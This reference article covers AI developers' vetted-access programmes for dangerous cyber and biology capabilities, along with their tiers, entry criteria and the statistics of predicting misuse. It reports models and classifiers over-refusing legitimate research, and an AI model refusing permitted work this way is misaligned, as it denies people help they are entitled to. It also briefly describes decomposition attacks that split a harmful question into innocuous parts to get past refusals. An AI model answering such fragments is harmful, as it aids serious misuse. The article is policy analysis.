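# Granting Dangerous AI Capabilities to Users Judged Trustworthy

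## Why AI developers vet users

In vetted access, an AI developer blocks a capability of its model by default and unlocks it for users who pass a check. Developers usually call this "trusted access", and a capability restricted in this way is a gated capability. During 2026, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied vetted access to parts of cybersecurity and biology. Most schemes divide approval into access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and permitted uses. The public and approved users may even use the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale and Claude Mythos 5.1 is open only to approved users, but according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, they differ only in their safeguards.

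### The dual-use problem

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with the example question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" An immunologist designing a vaccine needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. Both would type the same words, so the wording doesn't show which of them is asking.

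A programmer who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code may want to repair them or use them to break in, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out. In biology, legitimate and harmful projects can involve the same dangerous material as well as similar requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

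A system that sees only the request can make two kinds of error: it can refuse a legitimate request (over-refusal) or answer a harmful one (under-refusal). Under-refusal is harder to notice because an attacker does not have to ask for anything alarming. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a plainly harmful question, such as how to modify a virus to escape immune detection, into a series of ordinary questions. The model answers these even though it would refuse the original. Wybitul argues that making the model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick it out of its refusals) does not help, because the attacker has not tricked it into anything. Inferring the user's purpose from the conversation also helps little, because the user can easily invent a laboratory and a supervisor.

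Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 suggests how far a developer can get by examining requests alone. The company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and outputs, sent these questions to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users but chose it over delaying the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In August 2026 it reported that the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests in its tests. People asking about laboratory results or symptoms benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Better classification had let through the clearly harmless questions. The rest could not be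 judged from their wording alone, and Anthropic promised a trusted access route for the people who ask them.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security professionals were also running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave its models advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one working attack. The generally available GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only vetted users can access, completed 95.0%. The results show how much approval can change what a user is able to do with OpenAI's models, but they don't show how many refusals were mistaken, because the test didn't take into account who was asking.

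*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) observes that a developer who can't treat users differently has to release a capability to everybody or to nobody. Wybitul proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default but answering them for verified users. The strongest argument for this is that it reduces over-refusal. If the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, a legitimate user loses nothing and gains the option of getting verified. Safety is preserved as long as the checks stop nearly all adversaries. Wybitul holds that developers can make checks this strict, but offers no evidence that any particular check is strict enough, and most of the difficulty of vetted access is in meeting that standard.

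Reducing under-refusal burdens some users even when the checks work, because the developer must require verification for some answers that people now get freely. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule requiring verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries. But that figure is an average over all chatbot users, and the burden would fall almost entirely on people who study pathogens.

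### From structured access to trusted access

The idea is older than the programmes. Shevlane (2022) named it and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access*, when AI researchers were mostly debating whether to publish the code, the trained model, or only a description. Shevlane thought this was the wrong question for dual-use technology, because instructions detailed enough for the good uses are also detailed enough for the bad ones, and nobody can take them back once they are published. But a model is a tool as well as a piece of information, so a developer can keep it on its own servers and give people limited use of it without giving them a copy. The developer can then watch what users do, change the rules and cut people off.

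Shevlane distinguished controls on use that are built into the software from those built into the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged, vet the users, and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. Shevlane suggested granting access only to people "unlikely to misuse the model", or setting up tiers for different kinds of user. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to approved users in 2020. OpenAI's rules classified uses of the model as generally safe, disallowed, or subject to case-by-case review. Outside AI, Shevlane pointed to laboratories that print DNA to order and have to screen their customers' orders.

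*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, lists access restrictions alongside refusal training and monitoring as defences against misuse. It borrows heavily from banking and describes access controls in the AI industry as relatively undeveloped. It also cites early evidence that the models of the time did not meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause severe harm. By August 2026, however, Anthropic was describing Fable 5 as able to give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon.

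Developers launched these programmes soon after they came to believe the capabilities were real. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI had classed as high-capability for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for its Claude Mythos model, followed on 7 April. OpenAI added further tiers on 14 April, and two days later it announced a life-sciences programme for selected enterprise customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). On 10 August, it split its cybersecurity programme, by then named Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. Anthropic expanded its own Cyber Verification Program from one access level to three on 6 October. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dated 5 November, introduced an even stronger security model and invited defenders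 to join Daybreak. Anthropic has also been building a life-sciences programme with the US government and reports that the first participants have enrolled.

### Identity, need and predicted conduct

"Vetting" covers several different jobs, and a scheme can do one of them well while failing at another.

Most schemes start by checking users' identities. This is usually called know-your-customer (KYC), a type of check first required of banks to establish who a customer is and what they intend to do. An identity check alone does not predict whether someone will misuse a capability. For the moderate-risk categories in Wybitul's framework, a commercial service would verify each user for less than two dollars. Wybitul expects the main benefits to be an audit trail for investigators after an incident and some deterrence. Deterrence can work even when the developer doesn't know who is dangerous, because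 users know their names are on file.

Whether the applicant has a legitimate need is a separate matter. Shah and colleagues address it with a "use case policy", in which the developer decides which uses justify access and applicants submit a statement of intended use, much as universities make scientists submit protocols for dual-use research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* likewise asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses. Someone with a legitimate need could still misuse the access. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, needs attack tools for work but could also use them against somebody else's system. Conversely, an amateur with no employer or project to cite may be harmless.

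The remaining part of vetting is predicting what the applicant will do once the capability is unlocked. Shah and colleagues include both this prediction and the identity check in a "user policy". They suggest that developers ask for government identification and also screen a user's past queries to judge how likely the user is to try to undermine the safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also describes vetting in terms of prediction, referring to "trust signals" and "clearer signals of intent".

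In practice, developers combine these jobs. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak lists "identity and trust verification" as a single factor in its decisions, alongside risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* verifies identity and asks applicants to describe their security work. OpenAI presents identity checks as a clear and objective criterion that spares it from deciding arbitrarily who deserves access. A passport check can objectively establish who holds the passport, but it is a reason to trust the holder only to the extent that people who pass behave better than people who do not. Unless a developer expects deterrence alone to prevent misuse, it relies on this difference whenever it unlocks a capability for those who pass, even if it never scores anyone's dangerousness. The statistics of prediction therefore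 apply even to vetting schemes that developers do not describe as predictive.

### Measuring a prediction

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a gated capability and 100 of them are harmful applicants, meaning they would use it to cause serious harm. A vetting process flags some applicants as harmful and clears the rest. The numbers below are invented for easy arithmetic.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
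|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful applicants | 80 (true flags) | 20 (false clearances) | 100 |
| Harmless applicants | 90 (false flags) | 810 (true clearances) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

If the developer refuses everyone flagged and approves everyone cleared, it will approve 20 applicants who would do harm (false approvals) and refuse 90 who would not (false refusals). These are errors about people, whereas over-refusal and under-refusal are errors about single requests, and an approved user may still encounter them.

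Four figures describe the table:

- The base rate is the share of the population that has the trait before anyone tests for it. Here it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of harmful people whom the test flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless people whom the test clears: 810 out of 900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in fact harmful: 80 out of 170, or about 47%.

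People easily confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. This test catches four in five harmful applicants, yet more than half of the people it flags are harmless, because the harmless group is nine times larger and even a small error rate in it produces many false flags. A base rate of 10% also heavily favors the test, because positive predictive value falls as harmful applicants become rarer.

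Many tests give each person a score and flag anyone who scores above a chosen cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more harmful people but also flags more harmless ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen harmful person a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the test in the table produced only two results, "flagged" and "cleared", its AUC would be 0.85, because it flags the harmful person and clears the harmless one in 72% of such pairs and treats both alike in another 26%.

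An AUC measures only how well scores rank applicants. If a developer halved every risk score, the AUC would not change, but the scores would now understate the danger by half and so would be poorly calibrated. Scores are calibrated when predicted risk matches observed frequency, so that of the people scored at 10%, one in ten does the thing predicted. For the group in the table, a calibrated test would assign about 47% to each flagged applicant and about 2.4% to each cleared one, since 20 of the 830 cleared applicants are harmful. Calibration alone is also of little use. A process that gave all 1,000 applicants a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between them.

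A developer can't look up such a table for its own applicants, because the rows depend on what people would do with a capability that many of them will never receive. Yet the developer has to assume something about those numbers whenever it unlocks or refuses a capability, and each of the 90 people falsely flagged has done nothing wrong. The case for vetted access depends on whether anyone can predict misuse well enough and fairly enough to justify these decisions.

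## Deciding which capabilities to restrict

A developer can leave a hazardous capability open to everyone, limit it to vetted users, or close it to everyone. Intermediate options include lighter or heavier vetting, and sharing the results of a capability without sharing the capability itself. For example, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, even if they are not in the Cyber Verification Program.

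### Severity, demand and availability

The choice depends mainly on how much harm misuse could do, how many people need the capability for legitimate work, and whether attackers can get it elsewhere.

Developers often have to decide whether to restrict a capability while unsure how severe the harm from it could be. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory procedures relevant to virology. The trial found no statistically significant benefit overall, but so many participants in both groups failed to finish the work that it could have missed a real benefit. There were also signs that the models helped with some individual steps. Anthropic's warning about Fable 5 and biological weapons came about a year later. Trials like this are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on written tests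 and expert judgement.

Restricting capabilities by severity alone would block much security work, because penetration testers do what attackers do. When Anthropic explained its cyber safeguards for Fable 5, it compared how much each activity helps attackers and defenders, and considered whether the capability was available elsewhere. It aimed to stop the model from searching for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing much of the rest. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A model that could find Log4Shell before any other tool did would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it now gives them nothing because every scanner detects it. A restriction based on a capability being unavailable elsewhere therefore has to be temporary, and the developer must keep checking what other models can do.

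A capability should normally be open to everyone if it could do little harm or if anyone can already get it. Limiting access to vetted users makes sense when a capability is dangerous and hard to get elsewhere, but many people need it for legitimate work. Closing it to everyone makes most sense when the danger is great and few people need it for legitimate work.

### Where developers draw the line

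For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cyber activities into four categories:

- Prohibited use includes writing malware, extortion with ransomware, and sabotaging power or water systems.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic expected to block these until it could limit them to "known good actors".
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools already find.
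- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches, and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software. It prohibited them anyway because these techniques can do a lot of harm and often appear in real attacks.

By October 2026, Anthropic had opened much of the high-risk category to vetted users. In its Cyber Verification Program, the Defense Access tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Specialized Access extends this work to critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Every tier still prohibits some activities, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion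 and election interference. These are mostly acts against a victim, whereas the Fable 5 list also prohibited many techniques. A team hired to imitate a real attacker needs some of those techniques, so a developer that can vet its users has less reason to prohibit them for everyone.

Fable and Mythos are still one model with different safeguards in version 5.2, so Anthropic can move an activity from one category to another without building a separate model. It also has to watch its other models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test in which models try to rediscover published vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Restricting only the Mythos line would have left a comparable capability open, and Anthropic's programme also covers Opus 5.5.

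In biology, Wybitul proposes dividing a hazardous subject into smaller pieces of knowledge. Working with a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running specialised equipment. Experts would judge how often each piece is used for harmless and harmful purposes, then choose a check to match. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Wybitul concedes that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless research needs.

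Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built a more detailed scheme. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, which went through three rounds of expert review, and sorted them into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a very narrow range of topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or getting past the screening of DNA orders. Developers should remove this material from training data and refuse it to general users. The only exception the scheme foresees is for biosecurity specialists testing what a model still knows, after additional vetting.
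- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts) covers "dual-use research of concern", such as detailed methods for engineering viruses. Verified researchers should have access to it.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including general or widely known facts about dangerous subjects. A model should never refuse these.

The prompts vary in tone, length and directness so that a model can't pass by refusing whatever contains an alarming word.

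| Scheme | Open to all | Open to vetted users | Closed to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wybitul, pathogen biology | Basic knowledge | Protocols for CRISPR gene editing (identity check); viral surface proteins (biosafety certification) | Plainly harmful requests |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity in late 2026 | Secure coding, patching, finding vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development | Extortion, denial of service, mass destruction of data |
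| Marshall and colleagues, biology | Related Biology | Biomedical DURC | Catastrophe Avoidance, apart from specialist testing |

Marshall and colleagues would let the public ask about a dangerous virus up to a certain level of detail. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 still blocked whole fields, such as virology, after the August update. Narrower categories block fewer legitimate users, but they require the developer's classifiers to make finer distinctions.

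### What classifier mistakes cost

Requests that Fable's classifiers block go to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more requests from honest users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so the classifiers blocked a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests.

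Restrictions can also affect people who do no security or biology research. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

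Anthropic has since reduced the blocks. In August 2026, it cut biology blocks on elementary and medical questions by 85%. In September, it said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the earlier safeguards on Fable 5. Pogorelec reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 in November showed about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1.

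Anthropic attributes part of the September reduction in cyber blocks to its decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, rather than to better classifiers. The percentages also lack a starting rate, so they don't show how often the classifiers still block honest users. A developer could cut blocks just as sharply by letting more attacks through. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, which two outside organisations had helped to test. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the Fable 5.1 safeguards.

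Wybitul estimates that a check on every pathogen-related question would affect 0.85% of queries, and that existing classifiers wrongly refuse around 0.5%. Even a crude check would therefore affect not many more queries than developers already refuse by mistake. It could also inconvenience each user less, since users verify their identity once, while a classifier can block the same person repeatedly. When the classifier is unsure, Wybitul suggests, the system could generate an answer, log the exchange and run an extra safety review before showing the answer to the user, instead of refusing outright.

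### How long a restriction lasts

A developer can restrict only its own models. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the nonprofit SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted capability, people denied access can use that model instead, so the restriction mostly affects those who choose to comply.

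In the most recent estimate for cybersecurity, dated 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had earlier found a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In one AISI test of 70 cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the closed model Opus 4.6 four months after that model's release, The Decoder reports. Across capabilities generally, Epoch AI finds an average lag of about four months since January 2026, so restrictions on cyber capabilities may last somewhat longer than usual.

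These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of a head start a restriction gives defenders. Anthropic announced access to Mythos Preview for its first Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate holds for that model, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early October and early November, giving those partners a head start of six to seven months. The roughly 150 additional organisations that Anthropic announced on 2 June would have four or five months. Each week a developer spends deciding whom to admit shortens the head start by a week. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) was more optimistic, forecasting in June that many other companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months.

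The lag is an average, and an exceptional model may keep its lead for longer. Protection can end earlier if attackers steal access or if another company releases a comparable closed model with weak safeguards. Marshall and colleagues warn that attackers can give different parts of a project to different models and exploit whichever is most permissive. But closed models keep improving, so a developer that restricts each new model is always withholding roughly the latest six months of progress.

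### What defenders gain from a head start

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could use Mythos Preview to secure critical software before attackers had similar tools (Anthropic, 2026). The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities after about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

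Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

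That is 14%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release in detail. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic answers some of these objections in its own update, saying that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, and that publishing details sooner would have exposed users. It also admits that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. No comparable patching figure exists for the ten thousand flaws that the partners found in their own software.

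Low patching rates strengthen the argument that restriction merely delays attackers, who can wait for an open-weight model, while defenders outside the programme go without the restricted capabilities. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into Anthropic's cyber guardrails in April, while a hand-picked group of companies was receiving Mythos. Generally available models can also do much of the defensive work. In three weeks, companies used Claude Security, then running on the publicly available Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code.

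A head start of a few months can still give defenders substantial time to patch. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and six months covers two 90-day disclosure periods. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched the same code at the same time and exploited flaws immediately, while defenders waited for maintainers to fix them. This argument is strongest for organisations like Mozilla that can fix their own software quickly, and weaker for volunteer projects and anyone who relies on software whose makers weren't given access.

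Writing a patch is also not enough, because users have to install it. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Publishing many fixes at once can therefore show attackers what to target. The head start helps only the users who receive their updates before attackers have a model that can turn those fixes into exploits.

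In biology, defenders have no equivalent of a quick software patch, so the case for restricting biological capabilities depends more on keeping them from most people for as long as possible. Refusals by closed models can't do that once an open-weight model has caught up. Marshall and colleagues' proposal to leave the most dangerous material out of training data is more likely to last, because anyone who downloaded such a model would have to supply the missing knowledge themselves.

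## What to ask of applicants

Developers that restrict a capability ask applicants for identity documents, proof of employment or skill, and assurances about security before unlocking it. They often revise these requirements.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February as an "identity and trust-based framework". Security teams that needed more permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only programme. By June, OpenAI had three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got fewer refusals from the same model, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for tasks such as penetration testing. In August, the two upper levels became Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In security, blue teams defend systems and red teams attack them with the owner's permission.

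Blue reduces refusals on several general-purpose models for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red also gives access to the specialised cyber models. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, so Blue approval changes very little for someone whose job is writing exploits. The standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, also still apply to Blue users.

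Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, pay for a plan, and register a physical security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps to sign in. They then verify their identity through Persona, an identity-checking company. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this involves a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and "additional trust signals such as device health". Completing every step does not guarantee approval. OpenAI originally set 1 September as the deadline for adopting the security key, but its help page gives existing members until 1 October.

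OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. They fill in an intake form, and Persona then carries out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of KYC. After that, OpenAI runs its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides whether the organisation may use Blue, Red or both. Red customers must also enforce single sign-on, which makes staff log in through one system that their employer controls. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee access.

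GPT-6 Cyber has even stricter requirements. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI rated it "Critical", the top level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework and one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. At launch, only selected Red customers could use it. OpenAI planned to extend access to the rest over the following weeks and created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. Customers need approval for this specific model, and by default their software can reach it only from approved network addresses. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* adds that the company was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, so an applicant's location can matter as well as their record.

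### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic publishes more detailed criteria, which differ by tier and by type of applicant.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
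| Main evidence | Verified identity or business, and a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None |

Organisations must also attest to their security controls, and each tier requires more of them. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the authentication method must resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be acceptable. Red Team applicants already need phishing-resistant authentication, along with company email accounts, devices under the organisation's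 control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. The instructions on API keys conflict, because Red Team applicants must attest that they replace the keys every week, but the setup guide requires them to turn the keys off.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

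### Three applicants

The following applicants are invented, but the criteria are Anthropic's.

An independent bug hunter earns rewards by finding and reporting flaws in companies' software. She has a paid Claude plan and ten years of credited discoveries. As an individual applicant, she can get only Defense Access. She presents a physical passport or driving licence, may have to take a live selfie, describes her work, and accepts the terms. If all goes well, she has access in two days. It covers malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real. She can use it for bug bounties as long as she works independently and not for a client.

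Exploit development requires Red Team Access, so she may still meet refusals when she tries to demonstrate how serious a flaw is. Despite her ten years of discoveries, she can't apply for this higher tier because it isn't open to individuals. But if she registered a company, it would need only one item from a short list to match the criteria for a security firm, such as a recent credit in the company's name for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. She would also need the right kind of account and the required security controls, and Anthropic warns that matching the criteria does not guarantee approval. Still, registering the company could qualify her for more dangerous capabilities even though Anthropic would learn nothing new about her intentions.

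A two-year-old testing firm has eight employees, but no CVE credit and no accreditation from an industry body such as CREST. It can still qualify for Red Team Access as a smaller firm. To do so, it needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

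The firm meets the criteria if two of its eight employees have certificates and it satisfies the security requirements. It would have failed when it was eleven months old, and it would fail now if only one tester had a certificate.

Red Team Access covers only security work on the firm's own systems, so the firm has to apply separately to use the model for clients, which is its main business. The suitable option is a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate the model and review the finished work before clients receive it. Clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week, and each additional service needs its own approval. It probably takes the firm more than three weeks from its first application to get both Red Team Access and permission to use it for clients.

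A bank with an in-house red team of 40 testers can prove that it has a security programme by pointing to the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its leader, gives the approximate headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It adds staff certifications, published work or a redacted internal report. If it counts as a critical infrastructure operator, it must also show its listing in its sector's registry. With these documents and the right security controls, the team meets the criteria for Red Team Access, and all 40 testers fit within the limit of 75, which includes administrators.

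The bank might also want Specialized Access, since Anthropic gives interbank transfer infrastructure as an example of what that tier is for. To qualify, the bank has to show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough. If another organisation runs the transfer network, the bank may have no authority to test it. Anthropic reviews these cases with the US government and sets no target date. If the application succeeds, at most 25 people can have this access. The other testers would keep Red Team Access, and the bank's ordinary security staff could use Defense Access. Outside testers who work for the bank would have to apply through their own firms.

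### Google's programme and access to biology

Google has a comparable scheme for cybersecurity, the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced in September 2026 for selected Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google gave these defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model first, without the usual cyber guardrails, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Gemini 4 Carbon followed in late October, also only for vetted defenders at first, according to Kovacs's *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (2026).

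Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention an ethical check in their published criteria for cybersecurity. Applicants to the Fairwind Program contact their Google Cloud account team. Organisations in the program may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must use phishing-resistant authentication and track which employees use the model and how.

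Developers publish less about their biology programmes, which rely more heavily on institutions. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was open only to selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI considered their governance, their biosafety and security controls, and the intended use. Approved institutions received more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refused to help with weapons.

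Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers OpenAI's mainline models, also requires applicants to apply on behalf of an organisation. They must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. Permitted work includes vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees access. An amateur biologist has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue to apply for. OpenAI has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, which it offers to organisations that need its most capable biology models for frontier research.

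Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users a version of Mythos 5.1 whose safeguards allow professional research and development. In September 2026, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, Anthropic said it would expand the programme to the wider life sciences community. The announcement contains no entry criteria like those for cybersecurity, so a biologist, unlike the bug hunter, can't work out in advance what access they would get. In 2025, Anthropic was already examining users by hand before exempting them from its classifiers. It considered whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies, and how well they protected information.

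### What each kind of evidence shows

Evidence helps predict misuse only if harmful applicants are less likely to have it than harmless ones, so a certificate that is a genuine sign of skill may still be useless for this purpose. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 100 of them harmful, suppose that 90% of the harmless applicants hold a certain certificate. If 90% of the harmful applicants hold it too, harmful people still make up 10% of those who meet the requirement. If only 45% of the harmful applicants hold it, their share falls to about 5%.

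An identity document shows who is applying, so the developer can use it to enforce a minimum age, recognise people it has already banned, and apply country restrictions. It is little help in judging people with no known history of misuse, because having a passport doesn't distinguish them from other applicants.

Proof of employment makes it more plausible that the applicant needs the capability, and it means someone else can supervise them. It is harder to fake than a job title, especially if the developer requires the business to be at least a year old. But vetting an employer doesn't vet its staff. OpenAI's biology terms address this by referring to background checks "where appropriate" and to regular reviews of who has access. A background check looks at what a person has done, so it may bear on intent more directly than a certificate. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks organisations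 to attest to background checks but does not specify what the checks must cover.

Certifications show competence. The Offensive Security Certified Professional exam (OSCP), one of the qualifications Anthropic accepts, requires candidates to break into practice machines. Few people would go to that trouble without some interest in security work, so the certificate also supports a claim of need. But a malicious holder could probably do more damage than a novice with the same access.

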